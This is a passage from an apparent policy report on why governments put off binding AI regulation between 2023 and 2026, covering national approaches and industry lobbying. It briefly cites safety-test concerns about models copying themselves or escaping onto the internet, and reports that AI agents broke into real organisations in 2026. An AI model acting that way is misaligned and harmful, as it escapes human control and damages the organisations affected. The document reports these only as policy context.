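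The EU's experience supports the fear that early laws would lock in the wrong design. A country that had enacted the EU's 2021 draft would have needed to rewrite it within two years to cover systems like ChatGPT. But waiting also makes later change harder, as Collingridge's dilemma implies, because businesses come to depend on the absence of rules.

The fear that regulation would hurt domestic industry had the least evidence behind it. The white paper reported companies' complaints that the lack of cross-cutting rules created uncertainty and could "stifle innovation". After the October speech, IT Pro's *Rishi Sunak's stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* also reported that firms wanted clarity and oversight. These companies may have wanted only one set of light rules in place of several, and would not necessarily have welcomed licensing. But many businesses had asked for some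 form of regulation, while ministers claimed to be protecting them from it.

### Japan and Singapore

Japan had put its decision in writing two years before Britain. In the July 2021 report *AI Governance in Japan*, an expert group at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry judged that binding rules for all AI systems were unnecessary for the time being. The group preferred guidance that set goals for companies and let them decide how to meet them, because technical rules would quickly become outdated.

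In 2023 Japan chaired the G7, the group of seven large democratic economies, and took the same approach abroad. It launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May. On 30 October the G7 leaders published 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after release, have people attack the model to find its weaknesses, publish its capabilities and limits, and protect it from theft. The risks listed include models helping with biological weapons, copying themselves or training other models.

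The Japanese government had clearly noticed the risks of misuse and loss of control by then, since it put both into a code that six other governments accepted. The code has no penalties. A company that ignores it risks only embarrassment, and a company outside the G7 risks almost none. In April 2024, Japan's ministries combined their domestic guidance into the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which also have no penalties.

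Singapore offered companies tools such as its *Model AI Governance Framework*, published in 2019, and AI Verify, a testing kit that the government launched in 2022 and made open source in June 2023. A company runs the software on its own model, answers questions about its procedures and gets a report of the results against 11 principles. The kit has no pass mark. In 2023 it could test a conventional model, such as one that predicts whether a borrower will repay, but not a large language model such as GPT-4.

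In June 2023, an official at Singapore's media and technology regulator said the country was not looking at regulating AI. Her position was reasonable because officials in a country of about six million people could learn more by building tests with companies than by writing rules that OpenAI might ignore. In October 2024, Singapore's parliament legislated on a narrow harm it understood, banning deepfakes of election candidates during campaigns.

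### India's changes of mind

On 5 April 2023 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told parliament in a written reply that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", the Deccan Herald reported. The same reply listed concerns about bias, invasions of privacy, opaque systems and who is responsible for harm, according to CIO Insider's *The Government is not Considering any Law*. Vaishnaw said that a national strategy had raised these concerns in June 2018.

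Some people in India disagreed too. Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* noted that Sridhar Vembu, head of the Indian software company Zoho, had asked the government for immediate regulation a few days earlier.

The policy lasted two months, until another minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said in June that India would regulate AI through a planned Digital India Act. PTI's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) said the government had swung between extremes, and argued that a comprehensive law could soon be out of date. The Digital India Act did not follow. In March 2024 the IT ministry told online platforms to get permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models, but dropped the requirement two weeks later after start-ups objected.

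In November 2025 India published guidelines that favoured amending existing laws. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the government to explore a comprehensive law, and officials replied that existing law was enough, according to Hindustan Times' *Parliamentary panel calls for comprehensive AI law*. India already had some binding rules by then, including a February requirement that platforms label AI-generated content and remove unlawful AI content within two to three hours. Mint's *AI governance* lists further measures on share trading, online shopping and telecoms, some of them only guidelines or drafts.

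Vaishnaw reversed himself in October 2026. He said the risks had "crossed a threshold" and called for a law, Hindustan Times reported in *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*. He promised a consultation paper within a month, but it was still not out in early December because officials kept having to update it. "We get the paper ready and some more developments happen," one official told the newspaper for *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*.

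That official described the main practical danger of waiting, which is that a government planning to legislate once the technology settles may wait indefinitely, because AI has shown no sign of settling. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported that India was considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models, and possibly a bill in the next budget session. If parliament passes them, those requirements would be better informed than anything India could have written in April 2023.

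### Canada and Brazil

Canada and Brazil both had AI bills in their legislatures in 2023 that were drafted before ChatGPT came out, so those two governments did not choose to wait.

The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased output, monitor the results, publish a plain description of the system and tell the minister about serious harm. The maximum fine for the most serious offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious injury, would have been 25 million Canadian dollars or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was larger.

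The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to regulations that the government would write later. This addressed the worry about fixing the wrong design in place, since a minister can change a regulation far faster than parliament can change a law. But it left members of parliament voting on a law without knowing what it covered. Critics also complained that the government had consulted too few people, and that the official enforcing the law would work for the same minister who promoted the AI industry.

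Bill C-27 passed its second reading in April 2023 and went to a committee. That autumn the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed long amendments that listed high-impact uses and added duties for general-purpose systems. The committee had to consider these alongside a rewrite of Canada's privacy law, which made up the rest of the bill. It had not finished when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended parliament on 6 January 2025, which killed the bill. The next government's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would put less weight on warnings and regulation than on AI's economic benefits.

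In the meantime Canada had only a voluntary code for generative AI, published in September 2023. Its ministers had spent two and a half years trying to regulate AI, but the result alone would suggest that the country had decided to wait.

A commission of 18 jurists delivered a draft of Brazil's Bill 2338 in December 2022, and the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced the bill in May 2023. Like the EU's draft, it banned some uses and put heavier duties on high-risk ones. It also gave individuals rights, including to an explanation and a human review of important decisions. Fines went up to 50 million reais for each violation, or 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Brazil.

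A Senate committee spent more than a year on the bill, amid arguments over payment for copyrighted training material and whether social media algorithms counted as high-risk. In December 2024, the Senate passed a revised version that included duties for general-purpose models. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, then began its own review and had not voted by the end of 2025.

The two bills weaken the view that governments outside Europe normally made a considered choice to wait, since some thought early legislation was worthwhile but could not finish it. The bills also give some support to the case for waiting, because both countries had to rework them for general-purpose models, as the EU did with its own legislation, which took up much of the time.

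### Countries without leading AI companies

Most governments in 2023 had no frontier developer on their territory and little influence over one abroad. If Ghana had required OpenAI to test whether its models could help someone make bioweapons before releasing them, it would have had no staff to check the tests and no company assets to seize. It could have tried to block ChatGPT, but that would have hurt Ghanaian users more than OpenAI, and the model would have been just as dangerous everywhere else. The EU can make such demands because companies do not want to lose its market.

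These governments also had other things to pay for. Roughly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa had no electricity. The World Bank's 2026 report on AI in low- and middle-income countries still advises investing in electricity, internet access and education, and relying first on existing laws and voluntary standards, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. The report also warns about dependence on a few firms, mostly American and Chinese. S. Krishnan, the top official at India's IT ministry, said at its launch that times had changed since it was written and that people now described existential risks far more explicitly.

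On frontier AI, the 32 legislatures that did not mention AI in 2023 may have lost little, because a law from any one of them would probably not have changed how a Californian company trained its models. Their countries could still have joined international talks, and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the declaration at Bletchley Park.

The excuse is much weaker for present harms, because any government can set rules for its own police, banks and employers, whoever made the software. Peru passed a short law in July 2023 to promote AI based on principles such as privacy and security, though Stanford HAI's list for that year does not include it. Peru issued the detailed regulation only in September 2025. Kazakhstan and Vietnam both passed general AI laws in late 2025. None of the three has a leading AI company, so a country does not need one to legislate.

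### What waiting produced

South Korea is the strongest example in favour of waiting. In February 2023 a parliamentary subcommittee approved an AI bill that would have required the government to permit new AI first and regulate it afterwards. Civil society groups and the national human rights commission objected to that principle, and the bill expired when the parliament's term ended in May 2024. The new parliament merged 19 bills into one and passed it that December. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025.

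| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 26 December 2024 | 28 May 2025 |
| Fully in force | 22 January 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Most powerful models | Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks and monitor for incidents | No specific duty |
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring and lending | Extra duties, including risk management and human oversight | No specific duty |
| AI-generated content | Companies must tell users and label it | No specific duty |
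| Maximum fine | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None; the government can investigate and give advice |

The Korean law is better suited to frontier AI than the February 2023 version, which legislators had agreed on before GPT-4 was released. Its rules for the most powerful models apply to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. But a $20,000 fine is trivial for a company that can afford such a model, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

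South Korea could also learn from the EU, which had already classified AI systems by risk and chosen a computing threshold. A government that waits gets this benefit only if another government acts first. If the EU had also decided in 2021 to wait until the technology was clearer, South Korea would have had much less to study in 2024.

Japan has passed a general AI law but still has almost no binding rules on AI. The law sets up a headquarters under the prime minister, calls for a national plan and expects companies to cooperate. A supporter could fairly say that it puts into statute the policy Japan chose in 2021. Japan decided early that guidance was better than regulation, rather than waiting to find out what to regulate, and has kept to that decision so far.

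### Britain at the end of 2026

Britain is the hardest test of this view, because its government had promised to act when it understood more. In February 2024, in its response to comments on the white paper, the Sunak government wrote that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once understanding of the risks had matured, but it did not say how anyone would judge when that had happened.

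Labour won the election that July after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a weaker version of the promise in the King's Speech, the annual list of planned laws. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article from March 2026, people expected a draft bill by the end of 2024 and later a consultation, but neither appeared. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, had no AI bill either (Mondaq, *King's Speech 2026*).

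In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour supporter of regulation blamed "competing priorities" for the delay. This reason differs from Sunak's because it implies that the government ranked a law below other things, not that it thought a law would be premature.

By the autumn of 2026 AI agents had broken into real organisations, and parliament's human rights committee was calling for an AI bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that a backbench bill to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) had little chance without government support. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a new reason for not legislating. He said that British copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country, so he would not "do a bill for the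 sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law. Developers who copy material without permission risk being sued by its owners, but the law does not ban them from developing a model, and most people in Britain use models trained abroad anyway.

A few days later Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, made a better argument. He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it appointed four inspectors in 1833. He meant that expertise matters more than new statutes, and Britain has expertise. Its AI Security Institute, the renamed safety institute, employs over a hundred technical specialists and has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. But it has no equivalent of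 the Factory Act that the 1833 inspectors enforced, which gave them powers to enter the mills. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objecting that the plans brought no new power, timetable or duty on developers.

The government took a small step that month. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If parliament passes it, the clause would fill, three years late, the gap in Sunak's plan.

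On 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that his institute believed, but was not certain, that AI's abilities could soon outpace people's ability to control it. He wanted the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) found no timetable for a bill, though Burnham conceded that governments might need to start on safeguards before the summit.

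More than three and a half years after the white paper, Britain knew far more about frontier AI but still had no binding rules for the companies developing it. In 2023 the obstacle was a lack of understanding. By 2026 ministers were saying that they understood the danger well enough to be alarmed, but just as Britain seemed to be meeting the condition for ending the wait, the condition had changed to international agreement. That may also be a sound reason to wait, since the main developers are abroad.

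### Telling a decision from an excuse

Any government without an AI law can say it is waiting for better evidence, whatever its real reason. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, warned that a wait-and-see approach inevitably becomes "whack-a-mole", meaning that ministers respond to each new harm as it appears.

One kind of record that would help distinguish a decision to wait from inattention is a document from before the pressure began that gives reasons for waiting. Examples are Japan's 2021 report and Britain's white paper, along with the papers that led up to it. India's reply of April 2023 is weaker evidence because a minister contradicted it within two months.

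A government that has really decided to wait should also set a condition for ending the wait and make someone responsible for checking whether it has been met. Britain's plan for a duty on regulators nearly qualifies, since the government was supposed to use monitoring to decide whether the duty was necessary. Its 2024 statement about waiting for understanding to mature does not qualify, because no evidence could have shown that understanding was mature enough.

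A government that intends to legislate later will pay people to study the problem and draft a bill in the meantime, which is harder to fake than a stated intention. Britain paid for the study, but nobody outside government has seen the bill. Members of parliament can also ask for reasons. In India's upper house, a member asked the IT minister whether he planned an AI law and, "if not, the reasons therefor" (Rajya Sabha, 2024). The minister's written statement opened with the slogan "AI for All".

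Burnham's first months suggest that not every delay is a strategy. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the *Financial Times* as saying that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office. An UnHerd commentator thought he became "truly exercised" only after a cyberattack on the welfare department and a letter from the institute. Britain's lack of a bill in those months looks more like the result of low priority than of a decision to wait, whatever the official policy was.

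The most useful records would be private: Cabinet papers that compare a bill with the alternatives, drafts that ministers rejected, and notes of ministers' meetings with AI companies. Britain normally opens such files after 20 years, so historians should be able to read most of those from 2023 by the mid-2040s.

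## The view that AI companies delayed binding rules

One explanation for the lack of AI laws is that AI companies wanted to avoid regulation and had the money and knowledge to get their way. Some records that bear on this are already available. American lobbyists have to disclose their clients and the subjects they raise, and a journalist has obtained the European Commission's records of its meetings with OpenAI.

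In *Generative Influence*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) wrote that the surge in AI lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". According to an article the Deccan Herald reprinted in December 2023, many companies preferred non-binding codes, lobbied to soften proposed rules and played governments off against one another. Industry groups warned Europeans that regulation could put them behind the United States, while companies warned in Washington that China might pull ahead.

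### Three ways to delay a law

"Influence" covers several activities, and each would leave different evidence.

- **Lobbying against a clause.** A company asks officials to drop or weaken a particular rule. The evidence would be a document making the request, followed by a draft that changes in the way the company asked.
- **Supplying expertise.** Legislators who do not understand the technology learn about it from the people who sell it. If this matters, legislators should get much of their information from companies and repeat their assumptions, and those with other advisers should reach different conclusions.
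- **Offering promises in place of law.** Companies make voluntary commitments so that legislation seems less urgent. The evidence would be politicians who had planned a law and then shelved it, giving the commitments as a reason.

A company can do all of these while sincerely believing that a proposed rule is bad.

### Lobbyists in Washington

In the first half of 2023, Microsoft and Google together had 169 lobbyists. Many of them met legislators or White House staff to discuss AI legislation, according to disclosures cited in the Deccan Herald article. OpenAI registered its first three lobbyists, and a technology lobbying group announced a $25 million campaign to promote AI's benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met more than 100 members of Congress in the same six months, including the leaders of the House and the Senate. In May, Ted Lieu hosted a dinner for him with more than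 50 legislators.

The number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI nearly tripled, from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023 (Henshall, 2024, *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*). Public Citizen counted more, 272 in 2022 and 566 in 2023, because it included related subjects such as self-driving vehicles and facial recognition (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*). Corporations and their trade groups hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists in 2023.

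Technology companies accounted for only about a fifth of the lobbyists in these figures. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 64 people on AI-related issues, four more than Microsoft, and 53 of the 566 clients were in education. A bank that wants to use AI in lending has no obvious interest in whether OpenAI must test if its models could help someone make bioweapons. Some of the growth may also reflect relabeling. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology lobbying group, told Bloomberg Government that if you had lobbied on technology policy, you had "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist".

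Lobbying disclosures don't state what a client wanted, so a company asking for a safety law and a company trying to block one can file nearly identical forms. They also don't show how much a company spent on AI lobbying, because companies report one total for all their lobbying.

Public Citizen found 270 clients lobbying on AI in 2019 and 272 in 2022, so lobbying hardly changed during the years when Congress was ignoring the subject. Lobbyists had little to block in those years, apart from the occasional measure such as the data privacy bill of 2022. Lobbying surged after ChatGPT's release, as did hearings and bills. It therefore cannot explain why Congress had no draft law on frontier AI at the start of 2023, though it may help explain why there was still none at the end of the year.

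Lobbyists also targeted officials who were writing rules. Cheng and Tanglis found that the number lobbying the White House on AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth. President Biden signed his executive order on AI in the fourth quarter, so any lobbying to prevent it failed.

### Altman's testimony

On 16 May 2023 Altman appeared before the Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record, shows that senators were somewhat surprised to hear him ask for regulation. He said that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models" and suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above some capability threshold.

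John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms in plain English. Altman gave three:

1. A new agency would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
2. A model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet.
3. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards.

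This was far more than the EU's 2021 draft law would have required of OpenAI. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether an agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence. Altman said it clearly should.

The industry did not agree on this. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency to regulate the technology, she said, "I don't think so." She praised the EU's approach of sorting uses by risk. The law firm Pillsbury reported that at least four senators, including the senior Democrat and the senior Republican on the full committee, backed a federal AI agency. Altman's testimony on that question moved the discussion towards binding rules, or at least did not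 hold it back.

Altman was vaguer about rules that would have cost OpenAI money immediately. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked him to commit not to train models on musicians' copyrighted songs without consent. He answered that OpenAI's music generator was only a research release and that creators should benefit from the technology, but he did not make the commitment. When Graham asked whether a person harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue the company, Altman first said the question was beyond his legal expertise. When pressed, he said companies needed to have clear responsibility.

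Kennedy also asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend qualified people to the senator. It was probably a courteous answer to an odd question, but it shows how much a Congress without its own experts depended on the industry, even for the names of possible regulators.

After the hearing, Altman went on a 17-city world tour and met leaders including Emmanuel Macron, Rishi Sunak and Narendra Modi. Perrigo (2023) reports in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that Altman repeatedly called for global regulation on the tour.

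### Lobbying by teaching

Craig Albright is the top lobbyist at the Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM. He said that educating members of Congress about AI was "the primary thing that we do", according to the 2024 ABC News article *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. "We are pushing on an open door," he said. Varun Krovi, another lobbyist, said this works because a lobbyist who offers to answer technical questions, without asking for a vote, builds trust for later.

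Krovi worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, so supporters of stricter rules used the method too. They had fewer people and less computing power to study the newest models. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, compared academics' position to trying to explain something to a person in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

The lessons included a policy recommendation. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said that lobbyists' constant theme was "don't do what the EU has done" and that he had not heard anyone defend the EU. ABC News reported that both legislators and lobbyists attributed the lack of legislation to the campaign. Lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their success to clients, but legislators gain little by admitting that lobbyists swayed them.

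Beyer is also a counterexample. He heard the industry's message for years but also had university teachers, and he went on to co-sponsor the SAFE AI Act. It is hard to know how many of his colleagues would have done the same if they had also had teachers from outside the industry.

### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for industry influence in public statements. She studied all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She first sorted the witnesses by affiliation. Then she marked statements of one to six lines, grouped them by theme and wrote memos on recurring beliefs about AI.

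She found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman spoke of tools that might one day help to cure cancer, while saying that current systems could not. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the qualification.
- AI is inevitable. Blumenthal said of experts' calls for a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush.
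- AI is a national project. Witnesses and senators tied American companies' success to democracy, open markets and competition with China.

Leach argues that these beliefs make strict regulation seem futile or unpatriotic before anyone has considered it. The example of Blumenthal and cancer is persuasive on a small scale, because the senator treated a company's hope as fact.

The method cannot show where the senators got their beliefs. Leach coded the testimony alone, and another reader might have sorted it differently. She was looking for understandings that relied on industry framings or on older ideas of technological progress, and she gives quotations without counting how often each belief appeared or was challenged. In some of her examples, the senator spoke before the witness. She quotes a scientist from the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator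 Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the scientist at the third. Senator Dick Durbin called AI's potential "enormous" in his opening remarks at the first hearing, before any witness had spoken. The senators could have picked up such ideas in private briefings or from the news.

The witnesses were also less uniformly corporate than the paper suggests. Its text gives ten industry representatives out of 16 participants, but its appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight of them purely from the technology industry. Several others had past or partial ties to the industry. One of them, Gary Marcus, a scientist who had founded AI companies, told the senators that the big companies' plan "boils down to 'Trust us'".

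The largest difficulty for Leach's argument is that the subcommittee's leaders, Blumenthal and Hawley, sat through the hearings and then proposed licences for advanced models in September 2023. This was the toughest plan to come out of Congress that year, so believing that AI was inevitable and would bring great benefits did not make them lenient. However, neither of them proposed stopping its development, and Leach may be right that they never seriously considered it.

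### Witnesses at all AI hearings

Stanford HAI sorted the witnesses at every congressional hearing on AI since 2017. The last row of the table covers only the first year of the current Congress.

| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other, including nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| 2019–20 | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
| 2021–22 | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
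| 2023–24 | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 2025 | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

Industry's share of congressional witnesses nearly tripled over the whole period, while the shares of academia and government fell. But when Congress began to pay attention in 2023, it heard from many more witnesses both inside and outside industry, and industry's share stayed about the same. Academia's share recovered for two years. The shift towards industry came in 2025, too late to have caused the lack of a law in 2023.

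A share of witnesses is a crude measure of influence because it groups Montgomery, who opposed a new agency, with Altman, who asked for one. Stanford HAI also points out that companies now build most frontier models, so a committee that wants to know how such a model works has good reason to invite the companies.

### The White House commitments

In May 2023, after a meeting at the White House, officials asked the leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write rules for themselves. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told reporters in an article carried by the Deccan Herald that Microsoft sent in its suggestions and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, returned them with instructions to add more promises. "It was brilliant," Smith said. He thought officials working alone might have proposed impractical ideas, whereas this way the companies offered what they could do and the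 government pushed them to do more.

The White House announced the result on 21 July. Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection also took part. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, including for whether they could help with biological weapons or cyber-attacks. They also promised to protect unreleased models from theft, develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, and publicly report their models' abilities and limits. Most of the promises about models covered only those more powerful than any already on the market, so they did not apply to GPT-4.

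The commitments legally bound the companies to almost nothing. They provided for no inspections or fines, although the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might have acted against a company that publicly broke its word. Most of the companies were already using outside testers, according to the Deccan Herald article. The commitments were still worth having because they put the same practices in writing for all seven companies and gave critics specific promises to hold them to.

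There is little sign that the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House took the place of a law in 2023. Under their terms, the companies would follow them until regulation covering much the same issues came into force. Within two months Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had published their licensing plan, and by the end of October Biden had signed an order requiring developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. The White House could not pass a law by itself, and it is hard to see what else it could have obtained in the two months it took to get these commitments.

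The commitments may have done more harm by making a low standard look like an achievement. A company that wanted to keep future rules light would have welcomed the chance to write the first version. According to Henshall, many companies sounded cooperative about regulation in public but favoured permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings.

### OpenAI and the AI Act

The best-documented case of a company lobbying against particular clauses is from Europe, because Perrigo, a journalist at *TIME*, obtained documents from the European Commission under freedom of information law.

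Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. According to the official record, they worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September OpenAI argued in a seven-page paper that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Microsoft and Google were making a similar case. They wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that put a model to a risky use, which would have spared the companies that built the model.

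The paper made several specific requests, and the text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 met some of them:

| What OpenAI wanted | Parliament's text of June 2023 |
|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose systems | No such label; separate and lighter duties for foundation models |
| No high-risk label for AI text or images that could pass for human work | The proposed amendment was gone |
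| Exceptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | A new exemption for systems with little effect on human decisions |

"They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group that reviewed the paper for Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but objected to making them a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of policymakers and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

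The changes followed OpenAI's requests, which is good evidence that this kind of lobbying happened and reasonable evidence that it worked. This does not prove that OpenAI caused the changes, because larger companies also wanted them and some of them had merit. For example, treating every draft of a job description as high-risk would have created a lot of paperwork and added very little safety.

OpenAI did not get everything it wanted, either. Parliament's text still put binding duties on developers of foundation models. In May 2023, while that text was being drafted, Altman said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, a warning he would have had little reason to give if the company had been getting its way. He withdrew it within days.

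The American government also applied some pressure. At a meeting in Sweden that May, Secretary of State Antony Blinken criticised the EU for rules that could harm American companies, according to one person present. The commissioner Thierry Breton replied that the United States could not dictate European policy.

The European start-ups' lobbying came closer to changing the law's basic design. Mistral, a French company founded in spring 2023, was advised by Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022 and who argued publicly against strict rules for foundation models. That autumn France joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. A start-up with a few dozen employees could have more effect than Microsoft because a national government backed its position.

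### Why lobbying could work better in Washington

The companies' defenders can point to the EU, which passed the AI Act even though many of the same companies lobbied there and had documented success on some clauses.

But the same amount of lobbying could weaken a law in Brussels and prevent one in Washington. In Brussels a company could soften the law, but preventing it would have meant defeating a process that was nearly finished. In Congress a bill dies if nobody advances it, so an opponent only has to persuade one committee leader, or a few senators, to wait. This explanation fits the evidence fairly well, although it makes the structure of Congress at least as important as the companies.

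Congress also failed to pass laws that companies said they wanted. Senator Chris Coons pointed out at the first hearing that Congress had not regulated data privacy even though the industry had been asking it to. The industry was acting in its own interest, since it generally wanted a mild federal privacy law that would override stricter state ones. Still, Congress did not pass a privacy law when lobbyists asked for one, so its failure to pass an AI law does not necessarily mean it was obeying them.

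Companies' warnings also increased attention to AI risk. In May 2023, *What to Know in Washington* (Ross and Small, 2023) described AI leaders' call for safeguards as an "unusual request". Later that month Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Firms that only wanted to avoid regulation would have been foolish to tell governments that their product might kill everyone. Critics answer that such warnings also advertise how powerful the product is and draw attention away from present harms such as bias. Both effects are possible, but Congress was hardly talking about AI a year earlier.

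Tanglis and O'Grady counted 3,570 federal lobbyists working on AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres in 2025, about a quarter of the total and up from 2,210 in 2023. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Hawley told Quartz that the AI companies were "replaying what they did with social media". Yet Congress twice rejected a ban on state AI laws that year, although much of the industry wanted the ban. Companies seem to be better at preventing federal laws than at obtaining them, as one would expect in a legislature where most bills fail.

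Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reported that the White House's desire for frontier companies to succeed had largely displaced discussion in Washington of how to regulate them. By then the president shared many of the companies' aims, so it is difficult to separate the effect of their lobbying from that of his own agreement with them.

### Whether licences would have protected OpenAI

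Some critics suspected that Altman asked for licences in his testimony because they would keep competitors out, which would make his call for regulation a form of lobbying too.

The effect of a licensing rule on competition depends mostly on how expensive a model must be to train before the rule covers it. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with $1 billion in revenue spends 1 per cent of it on the licence, while a start-up with $20 million spends half. The larger company might willingly pay that if the rule ruined its smaller rivals. But if the rule covers only models that cost at least $100 million to train, the start-up needs no licence until it can afford such a model, and the licence then adds at most a tenth to that cost in a year.

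Altman told the senators at the hearing that oversight should fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft (GeekWire, 2023). He also said that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers, who let others download their models. This counts against the charge, though not decisively, because he did not give a number for the threshold at which oversight would begin. A low threshold would have hurt small developers whatever he intended. Even a high one might have hurt a well-funded challenger that wanted to publish its model, since nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

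IBM's opposition to licensing partly fits the critics' account. IBM was a large, established company but not a leader in frontier models, so a licensing system might have cost it money without giving it much protection. But IBM had also long argued for regulating uses of AI, so self-interest isn't needed to explain its position.

The companies' later behaviour is the best test. If OpenAI had wanted licences as a barrier against competitors, it should have wanted licences even more by 2025, when its competitors were stronger and more numerous. The New York Times' *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules* reported in March 2025 that companies which had asked for regulation were now lobbying against it. That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

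Altman's later opposition to licensing makes the barrier theory less likely, but it leaves the sincerity of the 2023 testimony in doubt. He may have changed his mind as China's models improved, or he may have supported licences only while Congress was unlikely to create them. OpenAI will now have to take a position on Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require the kind of approval that Altman recommended in his first testimony and opposed in the later one.

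## The view that voters gave politicians little reason to act

A company can more easily stop a bill if few voters will notice. In 2023 most Americans told pollsters that they were worried about AI and wanted the government to regulate it, but hardly any called it the country's most important problem. On this view, a member of Congress could ignore AI with almost no risk at the next election, and could expect little credit from voters for spending a year writing a bill.

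### How people can worry about AI and still rank it low

Every voter in a group can be concerned about an issue that is salient to none of them. Suppose that 100 voters rate their worry about three issues from 0 to 10, and that anyone who gives an issue 5 or more would tell a pollster they were "concerned" about it.

| Number of voters | AI | Cost of living | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
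| 29 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
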